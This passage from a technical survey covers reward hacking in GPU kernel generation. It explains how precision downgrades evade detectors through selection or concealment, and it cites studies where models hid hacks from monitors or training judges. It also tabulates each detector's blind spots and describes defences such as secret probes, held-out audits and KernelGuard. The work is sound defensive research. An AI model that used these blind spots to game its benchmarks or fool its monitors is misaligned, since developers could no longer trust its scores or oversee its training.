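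Whether the audit catches a downgrade depends on which peak rate is used to calculate the limit. On an H100, the audit would flag the 0.4-millisecond run if the limit were based on the ordinary FP32 rate, but accept it if the limit were based on the TF32 rate. Lin and colleagues don't say which rate they use for FP32 problems or how many submissions ran faster than the limit.

Liu and colleagues use a cruder safeguard during training, capping the speedup that counts toward the reward at 3x, because timing errors can produce much larger values and genuine speedups above 3x are uncommon. The cap limits what a model can gain from switching to TF32, but a downgraded kernel that runs three times as fast as the baseline still gets the full reward.

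## How agents under optimization come to slip past detectors

When developers reward a model for speed, they also reward every precision downgrade that their detectors miss, and optimization makes those downgrades more common. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the model's weights so it produces more code like what scored well. In an agent search, the weights stay fixed, but later attempts build on the best earlier ones. Either process can produce kernels that a detector misses, even if the model has no information about how the detector works.

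### Selection and concealment

Suppose a model writes 1,000 kernels, 100 of which lower the precision, and a detector catches 90 of those. The ten it misses are probably among the fastest, so they are likely to become starting points for the next round, and the kernels derived from them can inherit whatever helped them pass. This is *selection*, which requires no intent to hide. In *concealment*, the model has been told or has inferred that someone checks for reduced precision, and it writes its code to avoid discovery.

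In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming tasks that it could pass by overwriting the tests. In some runs, a second language model judged the code, and training penalized whatever it flagged. In those runs, 29% of the hacks came with an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in runs without a judge. The judge was slightly less accurate on hacks with explanations. Qwen3-4B wrote no reasoning before its answers, so it never planned in writing to use the explanations as a disguise. Selection during training alone could have produced them.

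Two experiments would help tell the two processes apart. Developers can sample the model before optimization to measure how often it lowers precision by chance. They can also train one copy with the detector and one without. If a disguise spreads only in the copy trained with the detector, it is a response to the detector, though either process could have caused it.

A sharper test uses one finished model and varies only whether the prompt mentions a precision check. If the model is concealing its downgrades, the downgraded kernels should contain more disguises when the check is mentioned. A habit that came from selection should appear with either prompt, unless the training prompts also mentioned the check. A written plan to get past the check would be the most direct evidence of concealment, but the lack of one proves little. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*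 (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues found that penalizing suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hack without revealing it in its reasoning.

Published evidence supports selection as an explanation for how precision downgrades get past detectors. Lin and colleagues used their checks as a selection filter, passing only the solutions that survived on to the next group of agents. The task required FP32 output, so any kernel that computed in FP16 had to convert its results back to FP32, and the fact that their agents did so is not evidence of hiding. Chance also plays a part, since Agarwal and colleagues report that kernels exploiting the absolute tolerance appeared in ordinary sampling, without any optimization pressure. Those kernels returned wrong values close to zero, so they are only indirect evidence about number formats.

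The strongest hint of concealment is the embedded compiled code described earlier, but Lin and colleagues don't connect it with reduced precision or report the agents' reasoning. No published study appears to have varied what the model is told about precision checks and counted how often it disguises reduced precision.

### What each kind of detector cannot observe

Selection favours the downgrades that a detector is unable to observe, so it helps to know these gaps in advance:

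| Detector | What it cannot observe | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Output tests | How a kernel computed a result that is within the allowed error | Choose inputs and sum lengths that make rounding errors stand out, and inspect the code |
| Probe inputs | What the kernel does on other inputs | Draw the probes at random and mix them into ordinary data |
| Source scans | Formats that the source leaves to defaults, libraries or compiled code | Set every default explicitly and inspect the machine code |
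| Machine-code inspection | Which instructions run, and how accurate the result is | Profile the run and measure the errors |
| Run-time measurement | Downgrades that save little time, and calls outside the profile | Measure the errors, and profile randomly chosen timed calls |

Source scans can flag code that has no effect on the result, so *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) confirms a hack only if the submission contains a known exploit, passes the ordinary test and fails a stricter one.

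All five kinds of detector can also fail if they examine a different run from the one the benchmark times. To close this gap, the harness can save the outputs of a few randomly chosen timed runs and test their precision after the timer stops.

### What happened when developers added checks

The Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains KernelBench, reports that the exploits appearing after each patch are often harder to detect than the old ones. The lab gives no counts, but a training experiment and an attack experiment provide some.

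Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write Triton kernels, once with and once without a check that at least one Triton kernel ran. They evaluated both versions with the check on. The share of kernels that were correct and faster than PyTorch rose steadily for the version trained with the check, but stopped rising after about 50 steps for the other. In a larger model trained with the check, hacks on KernelBench's chained operations fell from about 20% of kernels to about 3%. Its hack rate on single operations was 1.7%, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton, an earlier model whose training only required the code to contain Triton's kernel marker.

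Liu and colleagues measured these rates with the same kind of check that they used in training, so the rates don't cover other exploits. They also didn't test number formats. The trained models learned to pass the check with kernels that did very little. In one example, the Triton kernel did a trivial step that took 0.014% of the GPU time, and PyTorch did the rest. Liu and colleagues then added a reward for the generated kernels' share of the run time, which substantially increased the number of kernels at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch.

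Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, had one language model attack KernelBench's evaluation code while another patched it. After each round, a legitimate reference solution had to pass. To measure progress, they scored the same 133 attacks, which another model had written from publicly reported exploits, against successive versions of the code:

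| Version of the evaluation code | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 98% |
| Round 5, as patched | 5% | 0% |
| Round 5, with over-strict patches relaxed | 41% | 98% |
| Round 8, as patched | 0% | 0% |
| Round 8, with over-strict patches relaxed | 0% | 98% |

The patched code at round 5 seemed nearly secure only because it rejected everyone's submissions. It blocked the standard PyTorch function for compiling custom CUDA code, but the loop did not detect the problem because the reference solution never used that function. To catch similar errors in a precision detector, developers should run it on many kinds of compliant kernels, including ones that use precision emulation.

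The attacking model was still finding new exploits after 14 rounds, which matches the experience of KernelBench's maintainers. But the 0% in the table doesn't cover precision downgrades. Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it reached a 12x speedup. They set the threshold at 12x rather than 10x to exclude a few TF32 submissions, which they considered inaccurate but arguably legitimate.

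The closest published example of a precision detector inside the optimization loop is the agent search in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), where agents had 50 attempts at each of 50 KernelBench problems. Some candidates contained code to change PyTorch's matrix-product precision or TF32 settings for the whole process. The harness rejects such candidates, so they can never become the best attempt. The prompt also forbids lower-precision arithmetic in general, but Tam and colleagues treat it as guidance rather than enforcement. A conversion to lower precision inside a CUDA kernel would break the rule without triggering the settings check. Tam and colleagues don't report how many candidates the check rejected or what happens without it.

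As of early December 2026, no published study appears to put a dedicated precision detector into the reward used to train a model's weights. Existing training rewards leave room for precision downgrades. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* describes defences against six kinds of hack, none of which involves precision, and accepts any output whose largest absolute error is below 0.001. Rounding a number smaller than 4 to FP16 changes it by less than that, so an otherwise accurate kernel that rounds such outputs to FP16 passes and can earn extra reward for its speed.

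### Using a detector as a penalty or as an audit

Developers can use a precision detector to reduce the reward during training, or reserve it for auditing the finished model. The argument for a penalty is that the model otherwise learns to downgrade precision. Liu and colleagues give a correct kernel 1 point plus its speedup, which is capped at 3. A full-precision kernel that runs 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch gets 2.2 points, while a downgraded one that runs three times as fast gets 4. If detected downgrades got no points, a detector that caught more than 45% of them would bring their average reward below 2.2 points.

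This calculation assumes that the detector misses downgrades at random. If it catches every cast in the source but no TF32 default, a kernel that uses the default earns 4 points every time, and training will favour it. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors with random errors by flipping some of the true labels at random. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these detectors suppressed hacking at least as well as real ones that had been equally or more accurate before training. For a precision detector, this result favours fresh random probes over a fixed list.

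*iCoder-27B* (2026) argues that a detected exploit should receive no reward, because a smaller deduction could still leave the model better off using it. But one such rule, which prohibited kernels from leaving work to PyTorch, also rejected valid solutions with real speedups on KernelBench, which allows kernels to do so. The developers then applied the rule only to tasks that require it. A precision penalty should likewise follow each task's precision plan, or it will punish correct BF16 kernels.

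*MusaCoder* (2026) treats unusually large speedups as failures during training. This could catch some precision downgrades, but a model can still earn the reward by producing downgraded kernels whose speedups stay just below the threshold.

Training against a detector can make its readings unreliable. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, most runs still ended in hacking when training penalized what a judge or an activation-based detector flagged. Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking, but in the most extreme setting 40% of runs degenerated into mostly wrong answers. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* found equally low detector readings in runs with little hacking and in runs with almost nothing but hacking. Developers who see fewer alarms during training therefore need a separate audit to find out whether the precision downgrades have stopped.

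A held-out detector can provide that measurement only if its weaknesses differ from those of the detector used in training. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%, so holding out a second language model was not enough. For detecting reduced precision, it is safer to train against one kind of evidence and audit with another, such as source scans in training and float64 error measurements in the audit. This recommendation is extrapolated from results on a small model that overwrote tests, so it needs to be confirmed on kernels.

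Two systems already separate the checks in a similar way. *SpecBench* (2026) labels an optimization as reward hacking if it improves a public score without improving a private one, and its tasks include 43 GPU kernels. *Record-Remix-Replay* (2026) compares each candidate with one recorded run during the search, then tests promising finalists on additional recordings. By default, it requires outputs to match bit for bit, which would expose any downgrade that changes the recorded output but would also reject many valid reorderings.

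A third option is to drop flagged samples from training without penalizing them. This gives the model less information about the detector. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, dropping samples stopped the model from shifting its internal activations to evade detectors that read them, but hacks that those detectors already missed still spread. With language-model judges, it did not help.

### Defences against repeated attempts

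A benchmark can publish its precision rules but keep its random seeds and thresholds secret. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels on Ascend processors, describes the principles of its defences but not the details that trigger them. Zhong and colleagues offer some evidence that secrecy helps. On one task, models without access to the evaluation code never found a particular exploit in 49 attempts, while attackers with access used it twice. Developers should therefore share the evaluation code with their own red team but not with the agents they score.

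Secret probes give less protection when an agent can submit many times. If a random probe misses a particular precision downgrade 5% of the time, an agent that submits 50 versions has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. In training, the roughly 47 rejections outweigh the few successes, but a search keeps only the best attempt. The harness should therefore retest the winning kernel with fresh probes. A downgraded kernel has a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing three more probes.

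A benchmark can build every submission from source itself and refuse any other GPU code, including embedded binaries. The over-strict patches in Zhong and colleagues' experiment show the danger of blocking too much, so the benchmark also needs an approved way to compile custom CUDA code.

Lin and colleagues prepare the reference outputs and timings in a separate process, then send them to the process that runs the submission. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) keeps both its timer and its accuracy test in processes that the generated kernel cannot reach. Separation protects the reference from the submission's precision settings, but it can also break valid code. Zhong and colleagues had to remove one form of it because solutions that called cuBLAS directly stopped working.

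When developers improve a detector, they need to retest kernels that passed the old version, because those kernels may still be in use. The system in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* has a search tool that can show the model earlier correct kernels, choosing faster ones more often. If one of them contains an undetected downgrade, the model could copy it into new kernels. The system also stores evaluation results and reuses them when a model submits the same code again, which saved 227.6 hours of computation in three weeks. Unless developers delete the stored results whenever the detector changes, a downgraded kernel that passed the old version will still pass when it is resubmitted.

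A downgrade that went undetected earlier can also distort the scores of compliant kernels. Lin and colleagues use the fastest valid agent solution for each problem as the baseline for future scores, after a human reviews it. Suppose the minimum possible time is 50 microseconds and the best compliant kernel takes 100. If the baseline also takes 100, that kernel scores 0.5. If the baseline is an undetected downgrade that takes 70, the same kernel scores 0.29. Developers who find such a baseline need to replace it, recalculate the scores that used it and retest any later solutions that built on its code.

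## Combining tests, rules and language-model judges into one verdict

Every kind of test misses some downgrades and flags some correct kernels, so a benchmark needs several kinds and a rule for resolving disagreements between them. It can save compute by running the fast tests on every submission and the slow ones only on kernels that remain in doubt.

### A pipeline in order of cost

| Stage | What the tester does | What the stage passes on |
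|---|---|---|
| Declared precision | Writes the precision plan and states whether the task requires FP32 accuracy or FP32 operations | The rules for every later stage |
| Source scan | Searches for casts, precision settings and defaults | Suspicious lines and their place in the plan |
| Probes | Runs the identity and accumulator probes | The shortest format that the data passed through |
| Float64 comparison | Measures the error ratio on signed inputs and short sums | The kernel's accuracy compared with a trusted FP32 version |
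| Machine code or counters | Disassembles the kernel or profiles a timed run | The instructions that ran, and how often |
| Human review | Reads the evidence on the remaining cases | A verdict with a reason |

Once the plan exists, the source scan, probes and float64 comparison can run automatically on every submission. A match in the source should only flag the kernel for closer review, unless the match is a setting that the task bans outright.

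Machine code and profiles take more effort to interpret, so a benchmark can reserve them for kernels that an earlier stage flagged, that ran faster than the FP32 limit, or that are about to become a baseline. It should also use them on a small random sample of the kernels that passed every earlier stage, to estimate how many downgrades those stages miss.

The verdict needs more than two values. *MusaCoder*, for example, records cheating separately from compilation failures, crashes and wrong results. For a precision check, the useful categories are "complies", "lowers precision", "inaccurate for another reason" and "undecided".

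### When the results disagree

| Results | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The source contains an FP16 cast, but the probes and errors match FP32 | Unused code or precision emulation | Check which instructions ran |
| The source looks clean, but a probe loses digits | A default such as Triton's TF32 | Trust the probe and confirm it in the machine code |
| Low-precision instructions ran, but the errors match FP32 | Precision emulation | Repeat the measurement on harder inputs |
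| Only FP32 instructions ran, but the errors are large | An inaccurate algorithm, a bug or truncation by integer operations | Run the probes, then look for the cause in the code |
| The probes pass, but random inputs give large errors | A separate code path for the probes, or an inaccurate algorithm | Hide the probes in random data |
| Every output test passes, but the run is faster than the FP32 limit | Emulation, skipped work or different code during timing | Profile the timed calls and test their outputs |

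Error measurements settle questions about accuracy, and the executed instructions settle questions about which operations the kernel used. The task determines which question matters.

If a kernel runs TF32 tensor-core instructions but its errors match FP32, it may use precision emulation, or the test may have missed the reduced precision, for example because every input fits in TF32 or the sums are very long. The tester should repeat the comparison with short sums and with signed inputs that use all 24 significant bits. If the errors still match FP32, the kernel passes a task that requires only accuracy, but a task that requires native FP32 operations rules it out regardless of accuracy.

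### What language-model judges read

A language-model judge reads a submission and returns a label, usually with an explanation. It can recognize an exploit for which nobody has written a rule. Developers give their judges different material:

- Lin and colleagues have a judge read every submission before it runs. They use it for patterns that are hard to capture in rules, such as cached results and unauthorized file access.
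- *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* describes a judge that also receives the reference program, the measured performance and an estimate of the work a genuine kernel must do. Its labels are "No Issues", "Minor Issues" and "Gaming".
- The judge in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* has a list of known hacks and an extra label for unknown ones. It reads only kernels that have passed the reachability analysis.
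- In *GPUPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark for physics simulations, Claude Opus 5 reads each agent's logs as well as its code.

None of these judges specializes in number formats. A judge that reads only the source could easily miss the TF32 default in the earlier Triton matrix product. A precision judge should therefore also receive the precision plan, the hardware and software versions, and the probe results.

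Liu and colleagues consider language-model judges imprecise and prefer checks that run the code. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha object that how often a judge accepts bad kernels depends on the model and the kernel, so someone has to measure it separately, whereas anyone can repeat a fixed test. But a fixed test covers only the properties its designer thought of.

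### Two judges on 453 kernels

In *KernelBench-Verified*, two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, audited 453 kernels that had beaten PyTorch's TF32 baseline and passed the hidden tests. Each judge separately read the reference program and the kernel's source, measured speedup and memory use.

| Flagged by | Kernels | What the flags concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Neither judge | 405 | |
| Both judges | 6 | Four shortcuts and two legitimate optimizations |
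| Only GPT-5.5 | 34 | Mostly the handling of NaN and other edge cases |
| Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | Incorrect simplifications of transposed convolutions |

The judges agreed on 91% of the kernels, but mainly because both accepted most of them. Of the 48 kernels that at least one judge flagged, both flagged only six. The audit counts a kernel as a remaining hack only if both judges flagged it. This excludes the eight kernels that only Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged, although *KernelBench-Verified* itself describes their simplifications as incorrect.

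The judges also agreed on wrong verdicts. Both misjudged the two legitimate kernels, whose loops had a fixed length of 64 or 128, the exact size in the task. Fixing the length helps the compiler produce faster code. The judges probably made the same mistake because they had the same prompt, which told them to consider whether a kernel works for arbitrary inputs and not just the tested shapes.

Reading the code exposed a fault that tests with random inputs missed. One kernel for a loss function multiplied each row of predictions by the wrong target value. The task returned only an average over about a billion random numbers, so the result was almost the same as the correct one.

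In another case, the judges flagged the same kernel for different reasons, and one of the reasons was wrong. The kernel computes the running product of each row, stops when the product reaches zero and leaves the remaining outputs at zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 claimed that it would fail on inputs of 1 or more, but with such inputs the product never reaches zero, so the kernel doesn't stop early. GPT-5.5 correctly explained that the result differs only if an infinite or NaN value comes later in the row. *KernelBench-Verified* counts this kernel among the four genuine hacks, though it is correct for all finite inputs.

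None of the six joint flags was for a precision downgrade. The prompt included a question about whether type conversions preserve the required precision, but it also listed tensor cores among the valid techniques. The baseline also used TF32, so a judge could reasonably have accepted a TF32 kernel. The audit therefore can't show how many of the 453 kernels lowered precision.

### A flag that contradicted its own review

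A participant in a kernel challenge created by METR reported a clear false alarm. Contestants optimize a running sum on an NVIDIA A10G, and Claude Opus reviews their code for reward hacking (aaronjohnson, *Prefix Sum with Odd-Positive Masking*). According to *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, the participant added `num_stages=2`, an ordinary Triton setting for overlapping memory loads with arithmetic. The system rejected the kernel for reward hacking, even though the kernel passed the correctness test and the written review called it legitimate and found no evidence of reward hacking.

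The setting didn't speed up the kernel, which processed about 423,000 numbers per second, slightly fewer than the participant's baseline of about 430,000. Because the review and the verdict contradict each other, the fault may be in the software that converts the review into the verdict, not in the model's reading of the code. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but a harness can catch it by sending a person any submission whose label and explanation disagree.

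A harness can also test a judge's explanation by requiring the judge to name the line that lowers precision, the format it uses, and an input on which the kernel should lose digits. If the kernel returns the correct FP32 result on that input, the accusation isn't confirmed. In the running-product example, running the kernel on a row of twos would have refuted Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanation.

### KernelGuard: turning findings into rules

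At the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, presented KernelGuard, which screens submissions to live kernel competitions. The competitions' evaluation code is public, so people and agents can study it for weaknesses. KernelGuard combines three defences:

- **Static rules.** Experts wrote the initial set, which searches the source for known exploits.
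- **Physical speed limits.** These detect run times that the hardware could not achieve.
- **A language-model judge.** It can use tools while it looks for exploits. When it is highly confident of a finding, that finding becomes a new static rule.

A rule takes almost no compute to run, and a person can read it. Once the judge finds an exploit, a rule catches later copies. For example, the judge might flag a kernel that truncates FP32 numbers to TF32 with the constant `0xffffe000`, and a new rule could then search for that constant. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) lists another system, CAKE, that also builds its rules from past failures.

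Baslak and colleagues measured KernelGuard's effect in three competitions for AMD hardware, which received 182,798 submissions over 32 days. Before they added KernelGuard, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacks, compared with 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) afterwards. The comparison has no control group, and contestants' behaviour may have changed for other reasons. Undetected exploits would also make the later rate look lower than it was. The rates combine all kinds of hacks, so they don't measure how well KernelGuard finds precision downgrades.

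The speed limits probably contribute little to finding reduced-precision kernels. A conservative limit must allow for the fastest format the rules permit. *Improving Efficiency*, for example, flags a kernel only if it runs more than 10% faster than an FP16-based limit. On an H100, a large TF32 matrix product takes at least twice as long as that limit, so it passes easily.

Turning a finding into a rule also preserves any mistake in it. If a judge once mistakes precision emulation for a downgrade, the new rule will reject every later kernel that uses the same method. KernelGuard's audit mode helps developers find such rules. It takes known verdicts and manual reviews, reports on the rules, and can compare an old detector's results with a new one's. KernelGuard also has a strict profile, intended for review, that catches more hacks. A benchmark could use the strict profile to choose kernels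 for closer inspection and the default one for automatic rejection.

### How often an accusation is right

Even an accurate detector can produce many false accusations if most kernels comply. Suppose that 6.4% of submissions lower precision, as in Lin and colleagues' agent runs. A detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of compliant kernels. For 10,000 submissions:

- 640 kernels lower precision, and the detector flags 608 of them.
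- 9,360 kernels comply, and the detector flags 468 of them.
- The detector flags 1,076 kernels in all, and 608 / 1,076, or about 57%, of the accusations are right.

Suppose the tester now runs a second test on the flagged kernels, and that this test has the same error rates as the first but makes mistakes independently of it. It confirms 578 of the 608 downgrades and only 23 of the 468 false accusations, so 96% of the remaining accusations are right. But the two tests together miss 62 downgrades, compared with 32 for the first test alone.

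The result depends strongly on how common downgrades are:

| Share of kernels that lower precision | Accusations that are right, one test | Both tests must flag the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 82% | 99% |
| 6.4% | 57% | 96% |
| 0.37% | 7% | 57% |

The top row uses the earlier estimate for Lin and colleagues' FP32 tasks. The bottom row uses the hack rate in the AMD competitions after KernelGuard was introduced. As a defence makes cheating rarer, a larger share of its alarms are false, even though the detector hasn't changed.

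A second test helps less if it repeats the mistakes of the first. If it confirmed half of the 468 false accusations instead of a twentieth, only 71% of the remaining accusations would be correct. Two judges with the same prompt can easily make the same mistakes, as the fixed-length loops showed. A source scan and a probe are a better pair, because a misleading comment or an unused cast can trigger the scan but doesn't change the kernel's output, which the probe tests.

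Lowering the false-alarm rate also helps far more than catching the last few downgrades. If the single detector caught all 640 downgrades, 58% of the kernels it flagged would be real downgrades. If it still caught 95% but wrongly flagged only 1% of compliant kernels, that share would be 87%. This favours probes with one exact correct answer, because a compliant kernel should almost never fail them.

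### Zero reward, a second run or a separate class

The simplest penalty is to give a downgraded kernel no credit. Lin and colleagues do this for every kernel that fails validation, and *GPUPhysBench* treats any violation of its rules as a failure, however fast or correct the code is. Zero credit removes the incentive to lower precision, but with the single detector above, it would also deny credit to 468 compliant kernels in every 10,000 submissions. This penalty is better suited to verdicts supported by two different kinds of evidence.

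*Improving Efficiency* excludes attempts labeled as gaming but keeps those with minor issues, because the review took place after the runs and the agents had no chance to fix those issues. The study also found that once an agent had gamed a task, its later attempts tended to inherit the exploit, so it labels inherited cases separately and excludes them too.

Another option is to rerun the kernel at the declared precision. The harness can turn off TF32 in PyTorch, or set `input_precision="ieee"` in a Triton kernel, then repeat the correctness test and the timing. A compliant kernel should keep its score, so the only consequence of wrongly flagging it is a second run. A downgraded kernel loses the speed it gained from the shorter format but keeps the benefit of its other optimizations. The new time may be slower than the agent could have achieved in FP32, because the agent chose the block sizes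 for TF32.

This doesn't work for CUDA code with the conversions built in. The agent would have to rewrite the kernel, and the harness would have to report what was wrong. That feedback is useful if the agent made an honest mistake, but it also gives the agent information about the detector.

A benchmark can also score the kernel in a lower-precision class, against a baseline in the same format. In the earlier example, where PyTorch takes 8 milliseconds in FP32 and 1 in TF32, moving the generated kernel to the TF32 class would lower its speedup from 6.4 to 0.8. The benchmark needs strong evidence of the format before it moves a kernel, because an FP32 kernel that takes 7 milliseconds has a speedup of 1.14 in its own class but only 0.14 if it is moved to the TF32 class by mistake.

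### Should accurate downgrades be allowed?

Some benchmarks, including the one by Lin and colleagues, allow a lower-precision format if the output stays accurate enough. This rule applies to the result users receive, and it doesn't require guessing the agent's intentions or making an exception for precision emulation. It also matches common practice. According to *KernelBench-Verified*, practitioners routinely use TF32, and the loss of accuracy is negligible when running neural networks.

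The main argument against the rule is that a test measures accuracy only on the inputs it uses, so it can miss an FP16 intermediate that overflows on larger values. The rule also encourages agents to use the whole error allowance. In the earlier dot product of 4,096 positive terms, a kernel with 100 times the usual FP32 error could pass at a tolerance of 10^-4, and a program that chains many such kernels could become noticeably less accurate. Finally, agents that follow the declared precision would have to compete with faster kernels from agents that don't.

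The case for allowing reduced precision is stronger when the task permits it in advance, because every agent can then use the same formats. The task should also limit the error relative to a trusted FP32 implementation, using positive and negative input values with a wide range of magnitudes. Without advance permission, accuracy on a few random inputs is weak grounds for excusing a kernel that ignored its declared precision.

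### Contracts and end-to-end accuracy

The pipeline still needs a standard for what counts as acceptable. The two main options are a *contract*, which lists properties that every correct kernel must have, and an end-to-end test, which runs a complete AI model with the new kernel and checks whether the model gets worse.

Shah and Shrestha turn a contract into twelve tests. Some need no tolerance. For example, NaN and infinite values must appear in the same places as in the reference output, and five runs on the same input must return identical bits. The precision tests use calculated error limits. One runs the kernel in FP32, FP16 and BF16, and another is the check described earlier for an FP32 running total.

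Of 2,638 kernels that another system had accepted, 62.1% failed at least one test, and 39.5% would have failed at any tolerance. Most of the second group had replaced a NaN or infinite value with an ordinary number. *KernelBench-Verified* calls similar differences arguable and doesn't count them as hacks, so a kernel that fails these tests can still pass under its standard.

A contract can also include requirements that the task doesn't. When Shah and Shrestha tested 213 CUDA kernels from another collection, every one failed, mostly because the kernels supported only FP32 and the contract also required 16-bit formats. Without the precision failures, 43 kernels (20.2%) still failed. For fairness, Shah and Shrestha judge each kernel only against the precision it declares. A downgrade detector has to use the precision declared by the task instead, because otherwise a kernel that declares FP16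 could pass an FP32 task.

Fixed tests don't remove the need for human review. Shah and Shrestha examined 31 kernels that KernelBench's test accepted and their own test rejected. They judged that 16 were broken and 8 depended on the choice of tolerance, and they set aside the other 7 as out of scope. They also check their verifier with 19 deliberately broken kernels, including one that adds in FP16. The verifier must reject all 19 and accept the correct version. This check is useful for any precision pipeline after a change.

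*RealisticTritonBench* tests kernels end to end, using 31 tasks taken from real changes to PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang, another library for running language models. It inserts each generated kernel into the relevant library, runs a complete model and checks whether the model's score on a common benchmark falls. Across five language models, the generated kernels passed all unit tests on 43% of tasks, and on average 48% of those kernels also preserved the model's accuracy.

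Unit tests may not be enough. One kernel passed all of them, yet it lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The kernel added partial sums in an order that varied between runs, and it rounded them to the output's format where the original rounded to BF16. The differences were tiny, but they built up over dozens of layers and thousands of generation steps. *RealisticTritonBench* argues that the acceptable error depends on the model, the length of its output and the formats around the kernel, so a tolerance set for the kernel alone cannot determine whether its error is acceptable.

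The score can drop even if the kernel didn't lower precision. If the output format was FP16 or FP32, the new kernel rounded more finely than the original. Chance also moves the score, typically by about 1.3 percentage points for a model that answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly. If any drop counted as a failure, a harmless kernel would fail about half the time, so the 48% is hard to interpret without knowing how large a drop the test allows.

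*RealisticTritonBench* also argues that secretly lowering precision is counterproductive because the errors reduce the model's accuracy. This argument holds only for errors large enough to measure. A TF32 kernel could easily pass if the model tolerates TF32, even when the task specifies FP32. An end-to-end test can therefore show that a kernel is accurate enough for one model, but a benchmark that requires a particular precision still needs a contract.
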